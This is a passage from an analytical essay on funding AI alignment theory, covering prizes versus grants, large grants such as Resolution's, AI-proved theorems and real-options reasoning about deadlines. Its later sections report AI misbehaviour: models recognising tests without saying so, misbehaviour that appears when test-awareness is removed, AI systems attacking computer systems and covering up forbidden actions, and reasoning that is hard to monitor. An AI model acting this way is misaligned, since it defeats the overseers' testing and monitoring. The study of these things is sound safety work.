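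Officials had to choose between projects before seeing their results. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set aside one week for judging the initial applications, each of which described a problem and proposed solution in at most 500 words. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with help from an assigned expert, who did not sit on the final panel. This gave the institute a chance to learn more about the best candidates.

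The terms suit theory whose results can be described in advance. Applicants had to show clear objectives, a method, expected outcomes and "tangible outputs". If Garrabrant and colleagues had applied before they discovered logical induction, they could have said they wanted to know what it means to reason well about unproved mathematics, but not that their answer would involve a market of traders. A team that already had the definition and wanted a faster algorithm could have met the requirements much more easily.

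The institute pays monthly in arrears, after it receives reports on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. If a small nonprofit spends £40,000 a month and each payment arrives a month after the report, it needs £80,000 of its own money to operate until the first payment. A university can easily cover that. For a new group of theorists, the arrangement has some of the disadvantages of a prize, because they have to finance the work and show results before they are paid.

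Researchers also cannot count on another round. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards, it said applications would reopen in the summer, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. By contrast, HHMI's scientists could take risks partly because they knew one bad year would not end their funding.

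### One large grant

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Resolution will receive a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The two organisations confirmed the grant six weeks after they first discussed it. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder.

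Resolution says the conditions concern people and computers, not theorems, so it could spend two years on an approach that fails without losing the extra money for that reason alone. One of its stated goals is to produce evidence of why alignment is hard, so a well-explained failure would count as a result. This is closer to HHMI's tolerance of failure than the Alignment Project's monthly milestones are. Holding back $52 million also lets the donor learn more before paying it, and the value of that option depends on how much time is left.

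The grant relies on Coefficient Giving's judgement of one group of people. That is a reasonable way to fund research whose results nobody can specify, and a donor can judge the founders by their records. But a funder that spread its money over 60 grants could be wrong about 50 of them and still get ten useful projects. If Resolution's leaders share a mistaken idea of which problems matter, all its researchers may follow it. Resolution plans to work on several areas at once and to pass a small part of the base grant to outside researchers. This reduces the risk, but the same people still make the choices.

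Size also has advantages. Resolution relies heavily on AI, so it needs money for computing as well as salaries. It plans to pay well above nonprofit and academic rates, though it won't match the equity that AI companies offer. Few of the people it wants could take an unpaid year to compete for a prize.

### When the definition is the result

The choice between prizes and grants depends mainly on whether somebody can state the question precisely. ARC's history shows how a field can move from questions it can't state precisely to ones it can. In 2022, ARC could describe what it wanted from a reporter only with examples, so every clever proposal led to an argument about whether it needed a new counterexample. By 2026 it had a guiding idea, the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any computation with random inputs, some method that uses the computation's structure can estimate the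 average output at least as well as sampling does. Winer credits this idea and others like it with producing "a host of concrete technical problems".

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to one of those problems. With sampling, the expected squared error after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over every n is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a method based on structure could always do slightly better and keep the total finite.

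The researchers found such methods for several problems, including estimating what fraction of possible answers satisfy a random logical formula. But in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. ARC could have offered a prize for settling the conjecture in either direction, since judging an entry would only have required checking a proof, not having a panel decide whose vision of alignment was best.

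No contest could have produced the conjecture in the same way. Before ARC had the principle, it couldn't have told entrants what to look for, and a correct proof about the wrong definition might have won. ARC's staff developed the idea as salaried work. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's earlier prizes were either more educational or less central to its research.

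For most of agent foundations, a funder should prefer long grants that support researchers and let them change direction. Milestones could require an honest account of what the researchers tried instead of a theorem by a certain date. At renewal, a panel can ask whether the new definitions have led to problems that other people can work on. This test is imperfect because a definition can lead to many neat problems and still have nothing to do with real AI systems, but applying it is easier than predicting which definition somebody will find.

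Prizes suit formal verification well because a funder can publish a specification and pay for the first program that comes with a machine-checked proof. Anyone can compete without first convincing a committee. The funder should pay experts separately to write and attack the specification, because entrants will aim only to satisfy it as written. In interpretability theory, prizes suit questions such as how accurately a method predicts a network's behaviour, but finding the right account of what a network represents needs grants.

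A funder can also reward a definition after people have seen how useful it is. ARC's payments for proposals that predated its contest worked this way on a small scale. The funder doesn't have to specify in advance what counts as success, and the judges have more evidence than a grant committee does. But a theorist can't live on a prize that might arrive in five years, so these awards can supplement grants but not replace them.

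Once grants have produced a clear question, funders can add prizes cheaply. The main prizes in ARC's 2026 contest cost $150,000, about a quarter of an average award from the Alignment Project. A funder could set aside a small part of each large theory grant for prizes and let the researchers decide when they have a problem worth opening to others. The funder could also withhold payment until the winner had published a full explanation, to avoid the silence that followed Phase 1.

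## Does AI that proves theorems end the shortage?

An unreleased OpenAI model produced the counterexample to ARC's conjecture. In the autumn of 2026, unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. If producing a proof comes to cost as little as copying one, alignment theory may need less subsidy, or subsidy for different things.

### What changed in 2026

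On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena.

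The proofs seem to have taken very little computing for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. OpenAI estimates that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each success took about 32 hours of use. This excludes the computing used to train the model.

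In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had already understood it. Later that month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) described in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

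### What cheaper proofs do to the shortage

Proving theorems is only part of a theorist's work. Suppose a theorist spends three months finding the right definition and question, six months proving the theorem, and three months checking and explaining it. If AI cuts the six months to nothing, the theorist produces twice as much, and better provers can't raise output any further.

Cheaper research also changes which projects a company will pay for. In the earlier example, a company worth $500 billion could cause a disaster costing society $20 trillion. The table shows how much a project must reduce the probability of that disaster to be worth its cost.

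| Cost of the project | Smallest reduction worth paying for, company | Smallest reduction worth paying for, society |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.02 percentage points | 0.0005 percentage points |
| $40 million | 0.008 percentage points | 0.0002 percentage points |

A project that removes 0.01 percentage points of risk is worth $50 million to the company, so the company would reject it at $100 million but fund it at $40 million. Cheaper proofs therefore end the shortage for some projects. But a project that removes 0.001 percentage points is worth $200 million to society and only $5 million to the company, so the company won't fund it even at $40 million. At any given cost, the company still requires 40 times as much risk reduction as society does, because that gap depends on who bears the losses, not on what the research costs.

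### Definitions and the choice of problems

The problems OpenAI gave its model already had precise statements, which mathematicians had worked out over decades. Alignment theory has far fewer such problems. Nobody can ask a model to prove that an AI system is honest without first specifying what honesty means.

AI that proves theorems may make good definitions even less profitable for their authors. Someone who thought of a new definition once had months to work out its consequences before rivals caught up. A company with a strong prover might now do the same work within days of reading the definition. This shortens the author's head start and makes the definition more valuable to everyone else, who can use it sooner. Both changes strengthen the case for public or charitable funding.

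AI might learn to find definitions too, but no checker can confirm that a definition of honesty captures what people mean by the word. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, said the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code", according to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*. Inventing such a code takes more than routine calculation, but the conjecture supplied a fixed goal, and a checker could confirm that the code achieved it.

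### Checking and understanding

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version carelessly stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

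Real cases are harder to spot. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The company Axiom produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

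Checking the logic, by contrast, is getting cheaper. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can now have their results formally verified. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides prompts for self-contained papers of up to 150 pages. Very large proofs still need expensive hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

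A correct proof that nobody understands may also be of little use. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that formal proofs are valuable mainly when people can build on them. In February an AI company formalised a sphere-packing result that another team was already working on. The team found it easier to discard the AI-generated code and start again, with AI's help, than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues called most of the explanations in OpenAI's October release "impenetrable".

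This matters even more in alignment. An engineer who wants to apply a theorem to a real model has to know which assumptions are essential and which the model might violate, and a Lean certificate doesn't provide that knowledge.

An explanation of a proof is a public good, and volunteers sometimes supply it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) is a readable version of the AI's proof by four academics who worked through it. They accepted slightly weaker results to make the main ideas clearer. Neither Anthropic nor Physical Superintelligence paid them, and they don't intend to publish the article in a journal or at a conference. The conjecture was famous enough to attract them, but a theorem about idealised agents that only 50 people care about might attract no volunteers.

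### The Simons effort

On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI-made research. The foundation will choose which proposals to fund, including those for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can assess results and develop standards for reviewing them. The companies will supply AI tools and computing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Each company's share is $5 million, and Anthropic's includes computing and model access as well as money, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026).

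This is private money for a public task. OpenAI released hundreds of hard-to-read papers at once and left other people to work out what the papers meant. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Helping to pay for interpreting the papers is a reasonable response, and letting an independent foundation make the awards reduces the companies' influence over the reviewers.

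The $15 million is small for the task. It comes to about $21,000 for each of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals, which might buy a month or two of a specialist's time, and part of it isn't cash. The money also has to pay for other activities, and the companies have since released more proofs. They have a commercial reason to check their results, since mistakes embarrass them, but less reason to keep paying until other people understand those results.

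Governments already fund some of the groundwork. In October 2025, two institutes supported by the US National Science Foundation held a week-long workshop on expressing partial differential equations in Lean (Roberts, 2026, *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*). Less than a year later, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations of this kind. No single group has enough reason to pay for a good public Lean library, because any group that wants to check such work can reuse it.

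Alignment theory could use its own version of the Simons effort. A donor could pay mathematicians to check whether the formal statements in AI-written alignment papers match their English versions, and to explain the best results to engineers. This work earns little academic credit, so it would need decent pay.

### Access to the best models

A company can't easily keep definitions, well-chosen problems and clear explanations to itself once they are public, but it can decide who uses a model it owns. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* said on 21 September that a model in training since 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company was still deciding how to make such abilities more widely available. During such a delay, its own researchers can work on problems with tools that outsiders don't have.

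An exclusive model is a complementary asset in Teece's sense, like Google's search engine in the auction example. It gives AI companies a stronger reason to do theory themselves than they had when any good mathematician could compete with them. They can also share the model selectively, as Anthropic did with Physical Superintelligence. Aaronson said he didn't know how much of that success came from the startup's own research system and how much from the model.

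The companies also choose what to prove, and their choices may follow prestige. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that Anthropic's result was slightly stronger. A second proof is useful, but it probably added much less than a first result on a neglected question would have. The race resembles the earlier example of ten teams crowding onto a fashionable problem, except that here each team has a model few others can use.

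Outsiders may have to pay for security before they can use the strongest models. Resolution expects that AI companies may refuse to share unreleased models with independent groups that haven't invested heavily in protecting them, or may not be free to make that decision alone. If adequate security cost $3 million a year, it would take 30% of a $10 million budget but only 3% of a $100 million one. A few large nonprofits could therefore find it easier to get access, even if smaller groups have better ideas.

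### From wages to computing

Automated theory requires money for computing as well as salaries. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, which means paying for "lots of tokens", the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Before receiving its $160 million grant, it planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and prepare to raise at least ten times as much if the approach worked.

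Spending on computing partly avoids the problem Goolsbee identified, that new money for research may only raise researchers' pay. Alignment theory uses so little of the world's computing that doubling its use would hardly affect the price. A theorist with ten times as much computing may get more done, at least until checking the output takes all their time.

Underinvestment could therefore move from wages to computing, though probably not all of it. By OpenAI's estimate, computing for proofs is cheap, and a company could try 1,000 well-posed alignment problems for about a quarter of what it spent trying 4,000 mathematical ones. The bigger obstacles would be finding 1,000 such problems and persuading the company to try them. Donors can pay theorists to write the problems, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model if its owner won't sell it. A government might require or negotiate that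 access. Some donors might wait for cheaper public models if they think there is time.

### Can AI do alignment research?

AI has already contributed to alignment theory. The clearest case is the counterexample to ARC's conjecture, which showed that the researchers' guiding idea had limits. Another is Resolution's machine-checked version of Hironaka's theorem. In both cases people had already supplied a precise statement, and the AI's result could be checked.

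Resolution thinks theory will make alignment research easier to automate. AI systems can produce huge numbers of ideas and experiments, so people need ways to discard the bad ones. Resolution considers a proof "worth a thousand experiments" and even an incomplete proof worth hundreds.

Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 methods, of which 10 work. All 10 pass experiments, but so do a tenth of the bad ones, leaving 10 good methods and 99 bad ones. If a theoretical test independently removes nine-tenths of the bad methods, about 10 bad ones are left, so about half of the survivors work. Resolution adds that its theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof won't remove the need for experiments.

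*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the opposing case. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. Under this plan, an AI that honestly tries to help might still persuade people that a dangerous successor is safe. Two of the four researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also helped to found Resolution, which takes the paper's warnings seriously.

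Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear standards of success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Proving a theorem is crisp. Deciding what an experiment shows about a future model is fuzzy, and people's judgement about it can be wrong in systematic ways. They give five reasons why mistakes in AI-made research may be harder to find than mistakes in human research:

- Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss.
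- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under study that it was being tested for hidden aims.
- Copies of the same model share training and therefore blind spots.
- AI can produce so many papers that reviewers can't keep track of how the papers' assumptions overlap.
- The best arguments for safety may use ideas that no human can follow.

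Shared assumptions can make evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten studies find no sign of scheming, and a scheming model would pass each study half as often as an honest one. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. If they all depend on the same assumption and in effect count as one study, it falls only to about 11%.

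In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not happen in alignment, because people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They see two main ways to train AI for the fuzzy tasks. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break hard judgements into easier ones, for example through debate between AI systems. Neither approach yet includes a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

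Proofs answer part of this criticism. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it looks and however many papers it has already checked. But it can't establish whether the theorem describes the system that people are about to deploy. In the example of 1,000 methods, if the experiments and the theory rely on the same mistaken definition of honesty, the theoretical test may remove none of the 99 bad methods.

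Resolution plans to have models check their work against models from other families. This should reduce shared blind spots, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. As with prizes for verified software, a funder could also pay a separate group to look for flaws in the definitions before anyone spends much on proofs.

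## What is alignment theory worth when the deadline is unknown?

Most science keeps its value even if people find a use for it late. Laser eye surgery came decades after the laser, and Hironaka's theorem was also decades old when alignment researchers took up the learning theory that depends on it. But a theory of how to stop an AI system from deceiving people has to be ready before somebody deploys a system whose deception could be disastrous. After that deadline the theory may be worth very little, and nobody knows when the deadline will come.

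### Paying for the chance to decide later

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest further after learning more. *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, explains why such rights are valuable. In one example, a company can build a factory for $1,600 that would make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there.

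With interest at 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $2,200 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $600. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is worth $773 today, even though it gives up a year's sales. The extra $173 is the value of being able to decide not to build if the price falls.

The company can learn next year's price by waiting, but somebody has to do the research to find out whether a theory works. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman analysed projects of this kind in 1981. In their model, research pays nothing until the last stage, but each stage reveals more about what the final result will be worth. They showed that the early stages can be worth paying for even when committing to the whole project would lose money on average.

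Dixit and Pindyck argue that uncertainty is a reason to start a project if only doing the work can resolve it, and a reason to wait if it will resolve on its own, as with the future price of steel. A funder of alignment theory faces both kinds, because nobody knows whether a given idea will work or how much cheaper AI will make it to develop.

### A five-year project

Suppose a team has an idea for a theory of how training shapes a model's goals. Exploring the idea takes two years, costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of showing that it works. Turning it into a method that engineers can use takes three more years and $50 million. The method is worth $400 million if it is ready before the deadline and nothing if it isn't. The deadline has a 10% chance of falling each year. There is no discounting, so delay matters only because of the deadline.

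The chance that the deadline doesn't fall within five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A donor who commits the whole $55 million at the start can expect 0.2 × 0.59 × $400 million, or $47 million, and so loses about $8 million on average.

Now suppose the donor pays for the exploration and decides about the rest afterwards.

- After two years, there is a 16.2% chance (0.2 × 0.9²) that the idea has worked and the deadline hasn't fallen.
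- In that case, development has a 72.9% chance (0.9³) of finishing in time. That makes it worth $292 million, or $242 million after its cost.
- The expected gain is 16.2% of $242 million, or $39 million. Subtracting the $5 million for exploration leaves about $34 million.

The idea and its chances of success are the same, but the donor saves an average of $42 million by keeping the $50 million in the 84% of cases where spending it would be pointless.

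The table gives the project's expected value, in millions of dollars, for other deadlines. The last two columns assume that the donor decides in stages and that AI makes development either cheaper or faster.

| Yearly chance that the deadline falls | Even odds that it falls within | Commit everything at the start | Decide in stages | Development at half the cost | Development in one year, not three |
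|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | +14 | +54 | +59 | +59 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | −8 | +34 | +38 | +45 |
| 25% | 2.4 years | −36 | +8 | +11 | +23 |
| 35% | 1.6 years | −46 | about 0 | +2 | +13 |

Deciding in stages makes the project worthwhile until the yearly chance of the deadline arriving reaches about 35%. As the deadline gets closer, saving time becomes much more valuable than saving money. At a yearly chance of 25%, halving the cost of development adds only $3 million to the project's value, while finishing two years sooner adds $15 million.

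### Should a donor wait for better AI?

A donor may do better to fund exploration now even if AI will soon make research cheaper. Suppose AI will halve the cost of development within two years. A donor who starts exploring today will still benefit from the lower cost, because development wouldn't begin until then. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, exploring now is worth $38 million. Starting a year later is worth $34 million, because the deadline might arrive during the wait.

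Waiting makes sense only if it improves the exploration. If a year of progress in AI raised the idea's chance of success from 20% to more than 22%, the donor should wait. If that progress cut the exploration from two years to one, waiting would be very slightly better, since the project would finish on the same date and the donor would save $5 million if the deadline fell first. Both improvements are plausible for work that AI already does well, such as proving lemmas, but less so for finding the right definition.

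The AI progress that makes research cheaper may also bring the deadline closer. If development costs half as much but the yearly chance of the deadline arriving rises from 10% to 25%, the project's value still falls from $34 million to $11 million.

### What the forecasts imply

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people vary widely. In the late-2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Both figures imply a yearly chance of about 3%. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. The 2023 survey also asked the similar-sounding question of when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116.

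People who work on alignment tend to expect much less time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, says the team particularly values work that produces results within two to five years because it sees a large enough chance of powerful AI arriving in that time. Resolution says superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and it is trying to influence how companies train their models within two or three years. These are planning horizons, not precise forecasts, and people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to choose to work on alignment. But they have also seen AI advance a great deal since the 2023 survey.

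A funder who sees even odds of the deadline falling within three years is assuming a yearly chance of about 21%, which makes the example project worth $14 million. Even odds within five years would make it worth $27 million, and the survey's yearly chance of 3% would make it worth about $54 million. The disagreement therefore changes the project's value by a factor of about four, but the funder should pay for the exploration in all three cases.

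A funder who doesn't know which forecast to believe should average the project's value under each forecast rather than averaging the forecasts. Suppose the yearly chance of the deadline arriving is equally likely to be 10% or 35%. The project is worth $34 million at 10% and almost nothing at 35%, so its expected value is $17 million. At the average chance, 22.5%, it would be worth only $11 million. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the possibility that there is more time, so slow research can be a good investment even for someone who thinks the deadline will probably come too soon for it.

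### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody knows how likely an idea is to work or how likely the deadline is to arrive in a given year, but the funder only has to judge whether the chance of success is high enough. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, exploring an idea is worthwhile when it has at least a 2.6% chance of working. If the yearly chance is 25%, the minimum is 7.5%. An expert could probably judge whether a new method for checking proofs meets the minimum. But even an expert might not be able to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance for a new definition in agent foundations, where people may not have imagined what success would look like.

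The example also assumes that the donor knows after two years whether the idea has worked. If half of the failed ideas still look promising at that point, the donor pays to develop those too, and the value of the project at 10% falls from $34 million to $18 million. If every idea looks promising, it falls to about $2 million.

Google DeepMind's team had this problem with sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic's researchers had used to split neurons into features. The team spent much of 2024 on the method, hoping it might make any internal state of a model readable. It reports that after the first six months it had learned little about whether this was possible. The team had been measuring how closely the features reproduced the model's original activity, and the match improved, but nobody knew how close it had to be.

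The researchers learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a detector built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, and it mostly didn't. A donor who pays for exploration should therefore ask the team at the start what result would persuade it to stop. Many theorists could answer that, but someone looking for a definition may not know.

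Long timelines favour slow research only if nobody else would do it in the meantime. Suppose somebody else would produce the same method in ten years. The project then matters only if the deadline falls between the fifth year and the tenth. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the project's value drops from $34 million to $6 million. At 3%, the project loses about $5 million, because somebody else will probably have produced the method before anybody needs it.

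A financial crash in AI could change both the deadline and the amount of money available. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that the field's main donors, including Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could cut their giving sharply.

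Another comment in Chen's post suggests that this might not matter, since money for AI safety would be worth much less in that world. This may be right for urgent work on the next model, but it is probably wrong for theory. A crash would probably delay powerful AI, which would give slow research more time to succeed. With less money in the field, other people would also be less likely to produce the same results. A donor who wants to support theory through a crash should keep some money in assets that don't depend on AI.

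### Work now or later

Two researchers at Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, considered a related question about all work on risks to humanity's survival. In a 2014 essay, Ord pointed out that people see a danger more clearly as it approaches, so research on its details is usually more productive later. Other work is better done early. A field that starts in the wrong direction is hard to redirect, and training and recruitment bring benefits for longer if they begin sooner. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so extra money at the end can't speed it up.

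Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade, which ended in 2024, mainly on strategy, skills and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. The argument about steps in sequence applies especially to theory, where a definition has to come before the theorems about it. Resolution gives this argument as a reason to put different groups of theorists in one organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they have only six chances to build on one another's work.

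A year later, Cotton-Barratt argued that people should give extra weight to the possibility that a danger will arrive early, because only the people working now can help in that case. If it comes late, many more people will have worked on it by then, and one more year of work will add little.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the deadline falls in three years and an 80% chance that it falls in fifteen. The field will have done 1,000 person-years of work by the early deadline and 20,000 by the late one. If each doubling of the total is equally useful, an extra person-year does 20 times as much good in the early case. That case is only a quarter as likely, so preparing for it has five times the expected value.

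Philanthropic funding for the field roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, which supports Cotton-Barratt's assumption that later efforts will be larger. But the argument for prioritising early deadlines favours only work that can be finished in time. A five-year project doesn't help if the deadline is three years away, however few people are working on the problem. The possibility of an early deadline is therefore a reason to fund tests, monitoring and theory that is nearly ready to use. The case for starting a new line of theory has to rest on the chance that the deadline is later and that the larger future field will neglect that work.

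### Two interpretability teams change course

Interpretability teams at two frontier AI companies have moved away from long-term research. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that can produce useful results within 18 months. Short timelines, slow progress and the companies' commercial interests could each explain these decisions.

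Short timelines alone justify only a limited shift toward shorter projects. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, an 18-month project has an 85% chance of finishing in time and a five-year project has a 59% chance. The longer project is then the better choice if its result is worth about 1.5 times as much for the same money. If the yearly chance is 25%, the result has to be worth 2.7 times as much. A full account of how neural networks function could easily be worth more than that, if the researchers thought they could produce it.

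The evidence suggests that Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious work mainly because it doubted the work could succeed. The team says it was disappointed by the progress of its own and other people's ambitious work. Podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead" and that Nanda saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, but it also says that quick feedback would matter even if powerful AI were 20 years away, so a longer deadline wouldn't have kept the old programme going.

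The team had also seen simpler methods succeed. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing alignment tests had fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's group found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best version of this method needed only one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of research on them. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the case had strongly influenced him.

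Google DeepMind's team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. A company's researchers would probably say this whether or not it was true. But several critics outside the AI companies had been recommending the same approach, which is better evidence for the team's account. Much of the new work, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when tested, also has no obvious paying customer.

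Anthropic's reasons are more mixed. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this translation. One language model describes another model's internal state in writing, and a third tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. The first and third models are rewarded in training for accurate reconstructions, which are possible only if the description contains information about the state.

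Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This didn't require a general theory of how the model worked. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now bases monitors for models in use on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

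Lindsey's other reasons mostly concern problems that are already urgent. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody needs to find out why now.

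Private return is a more convincing explanation here than at Google DeepMind. A company whose model has broken into someone else's computers has an obvious commercial interest in explaining the incident and preventing another. Anthropic would keep much of the benefit of that work, but not of a published theory of neural networks. The public also benefits, so this doesn't show that the team chose badly. But the company would probably have paid for the new work even if it had no concern for the public, which is not true of the work it replaced.

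Both teams also have early access to new models and records of their training. Google DeepMind gives this access as one reason why Lindsey's group has done well with less structured research. One project supervised by Lindsey began with the question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model that seemed to represent that character. Google DeepMind's researchers aim to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and recommend extending that period no more than once. This is a real option with a very short first stage. It limits the time spent on ideas that fail, but it also eliminates any idea that needs a year to show its value.

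The first commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that demanding a plan for impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, and a third that this kind of curiosity had helped create the danger from AI. The team agrees that part of the field should do undirected research, but thinks too many people already prefer it. It also admits that it can't easily tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

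The judgement that full understanding is out of reach may also turn out to be wrong. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) returned to InceptionV1, an image model that had helped convince the field that networks are hopelessly tangled. In one well-known example of such tangling, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most of the tangling in InceptionV1 to flaws in its design and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% of them are after ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in language models can also be described briefly and behave predictably.

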